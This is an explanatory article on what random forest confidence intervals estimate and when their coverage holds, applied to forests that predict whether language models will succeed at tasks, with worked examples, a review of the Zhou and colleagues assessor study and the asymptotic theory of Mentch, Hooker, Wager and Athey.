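# Random forest confidence intervals and the estimated reliability of AI systems

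## What a random forest estimates and what a confidence interval claims

A random forest makes predictions by averaging the output of many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001, and it is now a standard tool of machine learning. Researchers have recently used it to predict whether an AI system will succeed at a task it has not yet tried. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) trained forests on the test results of 15 language models, using 19 numbers to describe each task. Such a forest returns a figure like 0.92. Anyone relying on the system needs to know how far off that figure could be, which a confidence interval, say 0.88 to 0.96, is meant to show. But a confidence interval is always for a particular quantity, and the 0.92 could be an estimate of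 at least four different ones.

### How trees and forests turn test results into a prediction

Each row of the table below is one training example, made up of a task's measured features and the outcome of one attempt at the task. The list of features is the task profile, x. The outcome, Y, is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The eight outcomes are invented, but the two features come from Zhou and colleagues, who grade tasks on scales from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Volume is the amount of material in one item. A single question containing ten easy sums has a high volume, though the arithmetic is no harder than in one sum.

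| Task | Logical reasoning | Volume | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| G | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| H | 5 | 3 | 0 |

A decision tree sorts these tasks into groups, one cut at a time. The usual procedure tries every cut on every feature and keeps the one with the smallest squared error around the group averages. The best first cut separates tasks with a reasoning level of 3 or below (A to E, four successes in five) from the harder ones (F, G and H, no successes), which reduces the total squared error from 2.0 to 0.8. The second group is all failures, so no further cut can improve it. If each group must have at least two tasks, the best remaining cut divides the first group by volume, separating A, C and E, which all succeeded, from B and D, one of which succeeded. The final groups are called leaves.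 To predict the result of a new task, the analyst follows the cuts to a leaf and uses its success rate. A task with reasoning 2 and volume 3 lands in the leaf with B and D, so the prediction is 0.5.

That 0.5 is based on two test results, and slightly different data would have changed it a lot. Suppose the analyst grows new trees by the same rule, each on six of the eight tasks. Without D and H, the tree predicts 1.0 for the new task. Without A and C it predicts 0.67, and without C and E it predicts 0. The average of the three, 0.56, is the prediction of a very small random forest. There are 28 ways to choose six of the eight tasks, so 28 such trees are possible. With a thousand test results, there are far too many possible subsamples to grow a tree on each, so software draws a manageable number of them at random. Most forests also restrict each cut to a random selection of the features,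 which makes the trees differ more from one another.

*Generalized Random Forests* (Athey, Tibshirani and Wager, 2016) describes a forest's estimate as a weighted average of the original outcomes, where the weight of a training example depends on how often it shares a leaf with x. In the three trees above, B, D and E each get a weight of about 0.19 and the other five tasks about 0.08 each. The weights of the successes add up to 0.56, the same estimate as before. So the forest's estimate for a task is an average over results on similar tasks, and the cuts determine which tasks count as similar.

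Some software instead has each tree vote for success or failure. In the example, two of the three trees would vote for success, giving a share of 0.67 rather than the average of 0.56. The difference matters because Wager and Athey (2017), in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests*, proved their theorem on forest intervals for trees that average the outcomes in a leaf and left voting trees to later work.

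### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

Growing all 28 trees would remove the randomness that comes from drawing subsamples. However many trees are grown, the estimate still depends on which eight tasks the tester happened to run and how the AI system happened to answer them.

To measure this second kind of luck, statisticians need a model of how the data arose. The standard model assumes that the training examples are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Independence means that one example carries no information about the next. Identical distribution means that every example comes from the same pool of tasks and from the same AI system in the same state. Drawing tasks at random from a large pool and attempting each one once comes close to meeting both conditions. Ten questions about one document are not independent, because a single misreading can make the system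 fail all ten. The i.i.d. assumption also fails if a tester sees a failure and looks for more like it, or if a developer updates the system halfway through the tests.

If the data are i.i.d., we can imagine repeating the whole study with new tasks from the same pool, new attempts and a new forest. The prediction at x would differ a little each time, and its standard deviation over these repetitions is the standard error. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Random Forests via Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests*, Mentch and Hooker (2015) ask what the results would look like "if we regenerated these data". For a plain success rate p over n tasks, the standard error is roughly √(p(1−p)/n), so 92 successes in 100 tasks give 0.027, and 9,200 in 10,000 give 0.0027. Forests have no formula that simple, because their thousands of trees reuse the same examples.

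The most common 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. A forest prediction of 0.92 with a standard error of 0.02 gives an interval of 0.88 to 0.96. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, justified them by their coverage, which is the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the quantity being estimated. For a 95% interval, that share should be 95%.

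Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% guarantee holds only "in valid applications", which means that every assumption behind the calculation must be right, including the assumption that nobody used interim results to decide what to analyse and report. The guarantee also applies to the procedure over many studies, whereas the particular interval from 0.88 to 0.96 either contains the true value or doesn't. To say that this interval has a 95% chance of being right, one needs a prior distribution over the possible true values, and the result is then a Bayesian credible interval.

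People often misread confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians interpret statistical results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and only about 2% rejected all six. Experience made almost no difference. Later researchers criticised the questionnaire's design, so the 2% may understate how many people understand confidence intervals, but the review found similar confusions in surveys that used quite different questions.

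### What "asymptotically normal" means

The forest interval borrows its 1.96 from the bell curve, and the licence to do so is a theorem of this form:

$$\frac{\hat\mu_n(x)-c_n(x)}{\sigma_n(x)}\;\Rightarrow\;\mathcal N(0,1)\quad\text{as } n\to\infty$$

Here the first term is the forest's prediction at x from n training examples, c is the centre around which predictions scatter from one study to the next, and σ is the standard error. The arrow means that, for any number z, the probability that the left-hand side falls below z approaches the corresponding probability under the bell curve as n grows. Statisticians then call the prediction asymptotically normal. The bell curve describes how the estimate varies between studies, even though each individual outcome is still zero or one.

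The theorem guarantees 95% coverage only in the limit, not at any particular n. If a system succeeds 98% of the time and a tester estimates its success rate from 20 tasks, all 20 attempts succeed in about two studies out of three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). The estimate is then 1.00, the estimated standard error is zero, and the "95% interval" is the single point 1.00, which misses 0.98. Actual coverage is therefore about 33%. With 2,000 tasks, it is close to 95%. This matters most for highly reliable systems, because failures are so rare in their data.

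### Four quantities behind one number

The formula leaves the centre c open, and the meaning of the interval depends on what fills that place.

By default, a random forest confidence interval is for the expected forest prediction, which is the average of the forest's predictions at x over all possible datasets. Mentch and Hooker say their intervals are for this quantity and "not necessarily" for the true one. The two can differ because a forest averages over neighbouring tasks. If the neighbours of x in the data are mostly easier than x, the forest's prediction will be too high. Repeating the study reproduces this error, and the width of the interval does not reveal it. Suppose the expected forest prediction is 0.92, the true chance of success is 0.88 and the standard error is 0.02. Then 95% of the intervals will contain 0.92, but only about 48% will contain 0.88.

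Mentch and Hooker still see a use for such intervals. A wide interval marks a region where the forest is unstable, and they also treat the interval as a reasonable range for the prediction if the forest were retrained on new data. But the 95% label overstates how often the new prediction would fall within that range. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two independent studies have the same standard error and their estimates are normally distributed around the same centre, the first study's 95% interval will contain the second study's estimate only 83% of the time.

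The quantity most people have in mind is the success probability μ(x), the true chance that the AI system succeeds on a task with profile x. Wager and Athey proved a limit theorem centred on μ(x), but it requires more conditions: i.i.d. examples, task profiles that leave no part of the feature space empty, a success probability that changes smoothly with the features, "honest" trees (which never use the same outcome both to place cuts and to compute predictions), and subsamples that grow with the dataset at a suitable rate. Mayala, Scornet and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic Normality of Infinite Centered Random Forests*, prove a theorem for each centre within a single model. They study pass/fail outcomes and a simplified forest in which cuts are placed without using the data, by picking a feature at random and halving its range. Their first theorem is centred on the expected forest prediction.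 To centre it on μ(x) instead, they add a condition that makes the trees deep enough for the bias to fade.

Both theorems apply to a single profile fixed in advance. Someone who scans hundreds of profiles and reports the most alarming one needs a confidence band that holds for all of them at once. *Asymptotic confidence bands for centered purely random forests* (2025) provides the separate proof this requires, again for a simplified forest.

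Even a perfect estimate of μ(x) is an average over every task that shares the profile. A value of 0.92 could mean that the system succeeds 92% of the time on each such task, or that it always succeeds on 92% of the tasks and always fails on the rest because of some feature that the profile leaves out. Retrying a failed task can help only in the first case. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a statistical model to separate the two kinds of variation. In an example from NIST's summary, *New Report*, a set of language models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tests, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. The models' results varied less between attempts at the same question on the table test than on the fallacy test, and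 more from question to question.

A user about to give the system a task may care only about the outcome of that run. The interval is of little help here, since the outcome will be 0 or 1 and the interval runs from 0.88 to 0.96. More test data shrinks the interval towards a point, but a single outcome at μ(x) = 0.92 still has a standard deviation of 0.27 and an 8% chance of being a failure. Any set of outcomes that contains the result with at least 95% probability must therefore include both success and failure.

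Regulators and buyers tend to want a system-level score, which is the average success rate over a stated population of tasks. This score depends on the mix of tasks as much as on the system. If 70% of the workload has a success probability of 0.92 and the rest 0.60, the score is 0.82. Reversing the proportions lowers it to 0.70, with every μ(x) unchanged. The score also doesn't show how likely the system is to succeed on a particular task. Zhou and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1's average of 79.8% on a mathematics competition gives no informed estimate of the model's success on an individual problem, however easy or hard.

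A confidence interval for accuracy also depends on which population of questions it covers. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the success rate on a test's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, the success rate across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has the wider interval because the test questions are themselves a sample, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual method of dividing the standard deviation by √n gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

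The limit theorems for forests concern the expected forest prediction and μ(x). Drawing conclusions about a single outcome or a system-level score takes further steps and assumptions. All of these inferences assume i.i.d. test results, which a tester does not have when choosing each test in light of the last one.

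## How forests are used to predict AI success and failure

An assessor is a separate model that predicts whether an AI system will succeed at a task, without running the system on it. Many early assessors used only the wording of the question. In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) turned each question into an embedding, a long list of numbers computed from its text, and trained classifiers to predict from those numbers whether a language model would answer correctly. To avoid testing every new model on thousands of questions, they tested it on a small reference set and used earlier models' results to predict how it would do on the rest. This worked about as well as an assessor trained on the new model's full results when the questions were like those in the training data, but all the assessors did much worse on unfamiliar datasets.

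All three researchers also worked on the study by Zhou and colleagues, which *Nature* published in 2026. Its forests' predictions stayed more accurate on unfamiliar material when the forests were trained on interpretable features instead of embeddings. Any confidence interval for such a prediction would have to account for the details of the researchers' data and forests.

### From benchmark questions to training examples

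Zhou and colleagues took their questions from 20 benchmarks, divided into 63 sets on subjects such as law, organic chemistry and date arithmetic. They drew up to 500 questions at random from each set, 21,996 in all, and filtered these down to 16,108. The first filter removed questions that GPT-4o rated as very subjective, very ambiguous or supplied with a wrong answer. A later filter removed about 12% of the remaining questions because two language models grading GPT-4o's answers disagreed on whether they were correct. The team had also excluded any benchmark on which models of GPT-4's level already scored 75% or more. Because earlier test results helped decide which tasks were included, a success rate on this collection does not measure the success rate on anyone's actual workload.

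GPT-4o produced the task profiles by following a written rubric to assign each question a level from 0 to 5 on each of 18 scales. Eleven scales measure cognitive demands such as logical reasoning, and five measure knowledge of particular fields. The other two are volume and atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in textbooks). As a rule of thumb, each extra level means about a tenth as many people could answer correctly. The nineteenth feature, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess would be wrong, so a question with four options gets 75.

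These features contain some noise. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 cases and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's ratings agreed with theirs at 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. When Zhou and colleagues changed only the order of the answer options in 200 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o changed some of its ratings.

The recorded outcomes also contain errors. Zhou and colleagues checked 100 grades by hand and found 98 correct. A 2% error rate hardly matters for a system that succeeds 70% of the time, but it matters a lot for a very reliable one. If a system fails on 1% of tasks and the graders misjudge 2% of its answers at random, the recorded failure rate is about 3%. A forest trained on those grades will therefore estimate a failure risk about three times the true one.

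The 15 language models came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The weakest, Babbage-002, answered 10% of the questions correctly, and the strongest, o1, answered 84%. Much stronger systems have since replaced all of them, so the results are now more useful as evidence about the method than about the models.

### The forests and their settings

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate forest for each language model using scikit-learn, a free Python library. They tuned the minimum number of training examples a group must contain before a tree can split it, choosing between 2, 50 and 200, and left all other settings at the library's defaults.

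In recent versions of scikit-learn, those defaults give a forest of 100 trees. Each tree grows on a bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement and equal in size to the training data. About 63% of the training examples get into a given tree, some of them more than once. With 19 features, the software chooses each cut from a random four, and a leaf may contain a single example. The forest averages the success rates in the leaves instead of taking a vote. The trees are not "honest", because the software uses the same outcomes to choose the cuts and to calculate the averages.

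These are ordinary choices for making good predictions, but they don't match the conditions of Wager and Athey's theorem, which covers honest trees grown on subsamples drawn without replacement. The theorem's interval therefore does not automatically apply to these forests.

A hundred trees is also rather few for an interval. If the trees keep splitting the data until every leaf contains only successes or only failures, each tree predicts 0 or 1, and a forest prediction of 0.92 means that 92 trees predicted success. If 100 new trees were grown on the same data, randomness in growing them would change that figure with a standard deviation of about 0.027. Larger leaves or more trees would reduce this noise. More trees would add little computing time, since training and testing the forests for one language model took about four seconds on an Apple M3 Pro chip.

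### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The study measures discrimination and calibration separately. For discrimination it uses the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For calibration it uses the expected calibration error, or ECE. The calculation sorts the predictions into ten bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of its tasks that the AI system got right:

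$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar p_b-\bar y_b\bigr|$$

Here n_b is the number of tasks in bin b, p̄_b is their average prediction and ȳ_b is their success rate. An ECE of 0.01 means the two differ by one percentage point on average.

Zhou and colleagues ran three tests of increasing difficulty. For familiar tasks, they divided the questions into ten parts, trained on nine and predicted the tenth, so the forest had usually trained on other questions from the same set. They held back entire sets to test new tasks, and entire benchmarks to test new benchmarks. They compared the forests with two alternatives that worked from the text of the question: a forest trained on embeddings, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that they fine-tuned to predict success. The table gives the AUROC, with the ECE in brackets. The averages give more weight to the more accurate language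 models.

| Test | Forest on 19 features | Forest on embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| New tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

These figures come from the 2025 preprint. The averages in the published supplement for the forest on 19 features differ from the preprint's by no more than 0.002.

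On familiar tasks, the forest and the fine-tuned Llama rank questions equally well, though the forest is better calibrated and Llama needed 300 hours on a graphics processor. On new material, the forest ranks questions better. The embedding forest does slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, which suggests that the wording patterns it learned were specific to its training benchmarks. The comparison with Llama is less decisive, because the team tried only two learning rates and the model was small by the standards of the time.

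The language models also differ in ways the averages don't show. For GPT-4o, the forest's AUROC falls only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For o1, it falls from 0.85 to 0.71, barely better than the fine-tuned Llama's 0.70. The forest for o1 is still well calibrated on new benchmarks, with an ECE of 0.015. It predicts the overall level of success about right, but is much worse than on familiar tasks at separating the questions o1 will answer correctly from those it won't.

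Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to the collection having few questions hard enough to defeat the strongest models and covering the space of possible task profiles unevenly. Eighteen scales with six levels each allow more than 100 trillion profiles, so 16,108 questions can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Many of the questions also have similar profiles. When the team thinned out the crowded regions, leaving 6,179 questions, their estimates of the models' abilities hardly changed. They expect better coverage to raise performance on new benchmarks to the level on familiar tasks, but they have not yet tested this.

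Zhou and colleagues also tried logistic regression, a much simpler method, on the same 19 features. Its average AUROC was 0.80 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks, so the forest itself added about 0.04 in each case. For GPT-4o on new benchmarks, logistic regression ranked questions almost as well as the forest and was better calibrated. Standard confidence intervals for logistic regression have existed for decades, so a tester who mainly needs an interval might reasonably give up some accuracy to get one. However, these intervals can be narrow and wrong if each extra level of a demand doesn't change the log-odds of success by the same amount.

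Results of this kind are easy to misreport. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article announcing the study, says the method has "approximately 88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, even on unfamiliar tasks. The nearest figures in the preprint are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for those two models on familiar tasks, and 0.85 and 0.84 on new tasks. An AUROC measures how well an assessor ranks pairs of tasks, not the percentage of its predictions that are correct, and it would stay the same if every predicted probability were halved.

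The same approach could in principle predict harmful outputs, with Y recording whether the system did something harmful. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by a secondary author of the study, proposes extending the method from abilities (what a system can do) to propensities (what it tends to do). This would need new features, since the present ones describe how hard a task is, not how likely it is to provoke bad behaviour. It would also need a great deal of data. If a system produces a harmful output once in 1,000 tasks, a collection of 16,108 tasks will contain about 16 examples, which is very few to train a forest on.

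### Why good calibration does not supply an interval

The study's results tables list an AUROC and an ECE for each forest, but no interval for any individual prediction. The supplement quantifies confidence intervals for its characteristic curves, which plot a language model's success rate against the level of one demand at a time. These intervals do not measure the uncertainty of a forest's prediction for a task's full demand profile.

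The forest for o1 has an ECE of 0.011 on familiar tasks, but individual predictions can be off by much more, because the ECE is an average over bins and errors within a bin can cancel. In the supplement's calibration plot for o1, the top bin has 8,926 tasks with predictions between 0.9 and 1.0. Suppose, for simplicity, that the forest predicts 0.95 for all of them, and that the true success probability is 0.99 for half of the tasks and 0.91 for the other half. o1 will then succeed on about 95% of the tasks, and the bin will add almost nothing to the ECE, even though every prediction in it is off by 0.04. The failure risk is 1% in one half and 9% in the other, which would matter to anyone deciding which tasks to give o1. More test results would give a more precise estimate of the bin's success rate, which already has a standard error of only about 0.002 if the tasks are independent, but they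 wouldn't reduce the errors of 0.04.

A cruder assessor can be better calibrated. Zhou and colleagues trained forests on a single feature, GPT-4o's rating of a question's difficulty from 1 to 5. Their average ECE on familiar tasks was 0.001, about a tenth of the full forests' ECE, but the AUROC was only 0.73. Such a forest can make at most five different predictions. Each is an average over a large group of questions, so it closely matches the group's success rate, but a law question and a geometry problem with the same rating get the same prediction. An assessor that predicted o1's overall success rate, 0.843, for every task would be almost perfectly calibrated on familiar tasks but useless for telling one task from another.

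Another reason the ECE can't replace a standard error is that it comes from a single study, so it can't show how much a prediction would change if the study were repeated. Two teams could test the same AI system on separate samples of tasks and each train a forest. One forest might predict 0.97 for a given task and the other 0.89, and both could still have an ECE of 0.01 because their errors cancel out across other tasks.

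Calibration is still worth checking because it can reveal a bias that the usual forest interval does not. If a forest is consistently too optimistic about many tasks in the same bin, comparing its predictions with new results will show this. Average ECE rose from 0.011 on familiar tasks to 0.037 on new benchmarks, which is a warning of this kind of bias, and the error on a single benchmark could be much larger than the average.

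To directly estimate a success probability of about 0.95 for a single profile to within 0.02, with 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly 456 independent tasks that share that profile. At that rate, Zhou and colleagues' 16,108 questions could have covered only 35 profiles, even if arranged for this purpose. A forest needs fewer tasks per profile because it also uses results from neighbouring profiles, so the precision of its prediction depends on how its trees combine those results.

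## Why an average of many trees is approximately normal

A plain success rate is approximately normal by the central limit theorem, because it adds up many independent results that each have little effect on the total. The theorem does not apply directly to a random forest, because the trees all draw on the same test results and so are not independent. The proofs instead show that the forest's prediction nearly equals a sum with one term per training example, and then apply the theorem to that sum.

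### A forest as a U-statistic

A U-statistic is the average of one function over every subset of a given size. Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be independent draws from one distribution, and let h be a function of s of them whose value doesn't depend on their order. Then

$$U=\binom{n}{s}^{-1}\sum_{i_1<\dots<i_s}h(Z_{i_1},\dots,Z_{i_s})$$

A success rate is a U-statistic with s = 1. The sample variance is a U-statistic with s = 2, and its h is half the squared difference between two outcomes. Mentch and Hooker showed that a forest's prediction has the same form if each tree is grown on a subsample of s examples drawn without replacement. Each Z is then a task profile with its outcome, and h is the prediction at x of the tree grown on that subsample. The eight-task example in the first section averaged three of the 28 possible trees, which gave an incomplete U-statistic. Averaging all 28 would give the complete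 one.

Most forests also choose features at random, so one subsample can produce many different trees. Wager and Athey define the forest as the average over every subsample and every random choice, which no computer could calculate. *Asymptotic Distributions and Rates of Convergence for Random Forests via Generalized U-statistics* (Peng, Coleman and Mentch, 2019) describes a small case with 1,000 examples, ten features, subsamples of 100 and three candidate features per cut, in which each subsample allows more than 10²⁰⁵ trees. The paper's theory covers forests as people grow them in practice, with one random subsample and one set of random choices per tree.

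Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1948 that U-statistics are asymptotically normal if the subsample size s stays fixed as the number of training examples n grows. But if every tree uses 100 examples, the trees never become more detailed as n grows. For the trees to benefit from more data, s has to grow with n, and then the subsamples may overlap more and more. The later theorems differ mainly in how fast s can grow.

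### Splitting the prediction into separate contributions

Suppose we fix one training example and average a tree's prediction over everything the other examples might have been. The difference between this average and the overall average is the separate contribution of that example:

$$T_1(z)=\mathbb E[T\mid Z_1=z]-\mathbb E[T]$$

Adding up the contributions gives the Hájek projection, named after the statistician Jaroslav Hájek. For a forest it is

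$$\mathbb E[T]+\frac{s}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}T_1(Z_i)$$

The factor s/n is there because each example appears in a fraction s/n of the subsamples. The terms of the sum are independent and identically distributed, so the central limit theorem applies. The remaining step is to show that the projection is close to the real forest.

A single tree's prediction is usually not close to a sum of separate contributions from each task. A simple example is a predictor that draws a subsample of s tasks and returns the outcome of the one nearest to x. A task's outcome affects the prediction only if no nearer task is in the subsample, so its influence depends on which other tasks are present, and a sum of separate contributions can't express that. If every task has the same success probability, the projection, which is the best approximation by such a sum, keeps only about half of the predictor's variance.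 (A task in the subsample with a fraction u of the pool nearer to x is the nearest in the subsample with probability (1−u)^(s−1). The average square of this probability is 1/(2s−1), and adding this up over the s tasks gives s/(2s−1).) For a predictor that returns the outcome of a random task from its subsample, the projection keeps only 1/s of the variance, or 1% when s = 100.

Subsampling solves this problem. A tree's variance is the sum of a part W₁ from the separate effects of single examples, a part W₂ from the joint effects of pairs, a part W₃ from triples, and so on. Averaging over all subsamples shrinks these parts at different rates, because few subsamples contain a given pair and fewer still a given triple:

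$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{tree})=W_1+W_2+W_3+\dots\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\text{forest})\approx\frac{s}{n}W_1+\Bigl(\frac{s}{n}\Bigr)^2W_2+\Bigl(\frac{s}{n}\Bigr)^3W_3+\dots$$

With 10,000 examples and subsamples of 100, averaging shrinks the part of a tree's variance due to single examples to a hundredth, and the rest to a ten-thousandth or less. If single examples account for only 10% of a tree's variance, they still account for at least 91% of the forest's. The forest is then close to its projection, which is close to normal.

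The argument works only if W₁ is not too small to begin with. Wager and Athey prove that for honest trees the share of W₁ is at least of the order of 1/(log s)^d, where d is the number of features. This bound falls slowly enough as s grows for a limit theorem, but it is too weak to be of much use for datasets of realistic size. For 19 uniformly distributed features and subsamples of 1,000, it guarantees a share of only about seven parts in ten million. A tester relying on it would need well over a billion test results to be sure that the joint effects are negligible. The true share may be far larger, as it is for nearest neighbours, but the proof does not show this.

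### How fast the subsamples may grow

Mentch and Hooker require the subsample size s to grow more slowly than √n, where n is the number of training examples. Two random subsamples share s²/n examples on average. With 10,000 training examples, that is 0.25 examples when s = 50 and 100 examples when s = 1,000. When s is well below √n, two trees rarely share more than one example, so they rarely share effects that depend on several examples jointly.

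Their theorem also requires that the covariance between two trees that share exactly one example not shrink to zero as s grows. Mentch and Hooker expected most forests to satisfy this condition easily, but Peng and colleagues point out that this covariance can be at most 1/s of the variance of a single tree. When outcomes are zeros and ones, a tree's prediction has a variance of at most 0.25, so the covariance is at most 0.25/s, or 0.0025 for s = 100, and goes to zero as s grows. As stated, the theorem therefore never applies to pass/fail tests with growing subsamples. Peng and colleagues also show that a slightly modified proof can replace the condition with one on the ratio of two variances.

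This ratio, R, is the variance of a single tree divided by the variance of its projection. It equals 1 if a tree's prediction is just a sum of separate contributions, and it rises as joint effects become more important. Peng and colleagues prove that the forest is asymptotically normal around its expected prediction if

$$\frac{s}{n}\,R\;\to\;0$$

If R stays bounded, s only has to grow more slowly than n, a much weaker condition than growing more slowly than √n. For predictors that average a fixed number of nearest neighbours, R is at most 2 in the limit. For any predictor whose weights depend only on the features, R grows no faster than s, which leads back to the √n rate. Both results assume that the noise in the outcomes has the same distribution everywhere. Pass/fail outcomes don't meet this assumption, because their variance, μ(x)(1−μ(x)), changes with the success probability. For ordinary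 trees, which use the outcomes to choose their cuts, Peng and colleagues leave the size of R as an open problem. Under some conditions on the tails of the tree predictions, the number of trees can grow at any rate, so the result does not require a very large number of trees.

The error of the normal approximation at a given n also has a known bound, but the bound can be large. For nearest-neighbour prediction with n = 10,000 and s = 100, one of its two terms alone allows the true probabilities to differ from the bell curve's by 0.24. Reducing that term to 0.01 with the same subsample size would take almost six million examples. The real error is often much smaller than this worst-case bound, but the theorem can't be used to determine how accurate a 95% interval is.

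### What Wager and Athey assume

Wager and Athey prove two normal limits for the forest's prediction, one centred on its expected value (Theorem 8) and the other on the success probability μ(x) (Theorem 1).

Both theorems assume i.i.d. examples with continuous features, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The features' joint density must have an upper limit, so that examples never pile up on a single profile. Theorem 1 also needs a lower limit above zero, so that some examples eventually fall near every profile. (Wager and Athey state Theorem 1 for independent, uniformly distributed features, but add that the two limits are enough.) The success probability must be Lipschitz continuous, which means that its change per unit of distance between profiles is capped. The average squared outcome must also be Lipschitz continuous, but it equals the success probability when outcomes are zeros and ones. The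 outcome at x must have non-zero variance, so μ(x) cannot be exactly 0 or 1. Another condition rules out outcomes with very heavy tails, which zeros and ones never have.

The trees have to be symmetric, regular, random-split and honest. In a symmetric tree, the order of the rows in the dataset doesn't affect the prediction. In a regular tree, every cut leaves at least a fixed fraction of the examples on each side. In Theorem 1, this fraction can be anything up to 0.2. Cutting continues until each leaf has between k and 2k−1 examples, for some fixed k. In a random-split tree, every feature has at least some minimum chance of being used for each cut. Regularity and random splits make the leaves shrink in every direction as s grows, so the examples sharing a leaf with x become more similar to it.

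Theorem 8 requires s(log n)^d/n to go to zero, so s can grow almost as fast as n. Theorem 1 takes s proportional to n^β, where β is below 1 but large enough to keep the bias small.

Honesty is the condition that departs furthest from common practice. The usual way to meet it is to divide each tree's subsample in half at random, place the cuts with one half and compute the leaf averages with the other. No data goes to waste, because an example that places cuts in one tree supplies outcomes in another. The prediction of any tree that averages its leaves has the form

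$$T=\sum_i S_iY_i$$

where Sᵢ is the weight of example i, which is zero outside the leaf that contains x. In an honest tree, once we know an example's features, its outcome carries no further information about its weight. Flipping a result from failure to success changes the prediction by exactly the weight of that example. In an ordinary tree, the same flip can move a cut, put different tasks in the leaf and change all the weights at once. The proof uses honesty to calculate the separate contribution of each example, and without it that calculation breaks down.

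*Asymptotic Theory for Random Forests* (Wager, 2014) gives an extreme example of a tree that is not honest. Among the tasks that could end up alone in a leaf with x, the tree finds one that succeeded and chooses its splits to isolate that task with x. With enough data, such a task almost always exists, so the tree predicts 1 whatever the true probability is. Ordinary trees are not built this way, but in a simulation with a constant success rate of 1%, an ordinary forest predicted 3.5% in one corner of the feature space. Wager still considered the effect too subtle to matter in most applications and expected the theory to be a useful guide to ordinary forests, but he and Athey later concluded that honesty appears to be necessary for a normal limit centred on μ(x) at every profile.

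The weighted-average form also explains why the theorem leaves out trees that predict by majority vote. In a remark on Theorem 1, Wager and Athey note that the theorem covers outcomes of zero and one when each leaf holds a single example, which was the default for classification in R's randomForest package. With larger leaves, the proof still works for trees that average but not for trees that vote, because a majority vote is not a weighted average of outcomes. Changing one outcome may have no effect on the vote or may flip the tree's prediction.

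### What happens when one test result dominates

The central limit theorem fails if one term makes up a large part of the sum. A forest therefore needs algorithmic stability, meaning that changing a few training examples changes its prediction only slightly. Subsampling provides some stability automatically. Each tree is trained on s of the n test results, so a single result is used in a fraction s/n of the trees. Since each tree's prediction lies between 0 and 1, replacing that result can change the forest's prediction by at most s/n.

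This change has to be small relative to the standard error. For nearest-neighbour prediction with a success probability of 0.9 for all tasks, n = 10,000 and s = 100, the standard error is about 0.021. Flipping the result on the nearest task changes the prediction by 0.01, almost half a standard error. If n rises to a million while s stays at 100, the change falls to about 5% of a standard error. This is why the theorems need s/n to go to zero, since a fixed s/n is not enough in general. R is a closely related quantity, which Peng and colleagues interpret as the potential influence of a single observation on a tree.

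Xu, Zhu and Shao (2022), in *On Variance Estimation of Random Forests with Infinite-Order U-statistics*, show what can go wrong when s is a fixed proportion of n, which is a common choice in practice. They number the tasks by their distance from x and assume that all outcomes have the same distribution. Each "tree" returns the outcome of the nearest task in its subsample. The weight of the i-th nearest task in the forest is then the share of subsamples that contain it but none of the nearer ones:

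$$a_i=\binom{n-i}{s-1}\bigg/\binom{n}{s}$$

The nearest task gets a weight of s/n, the fraction of subsamples that include it. If s = n/2, that weight is 1/2. The second nearest task counts only when the subsample includes it but not the nearest, so its weight is about 1/4. The third gets about 1/8, and so on. A million more tests barely change these weights, so the variance never goes to zero, and the forest is only as precise as a plain average of three test results.

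Suppose each task has a success probability of 0.5. The prediction, ½Y₁ + ¼Y₂ + ⅛Y₃ + …, is then a number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits are fair coin flips, so its distribution is flat rather than bell-shaped. Even if the analyst knew the correct standard error, 0.29, the 95% interval would extend 0.57 in each direction and always cover the true value. With a success probability of 0.9, the standard error is 0.17 and the interval extends 0.34 in each direction. In one study out of ten, the system fails the nearest task, so the prediction is at most 0.5 and the interval ends below 0.9. Coverage is about 90%, and nearly all the misses underestimate the system's reliability.

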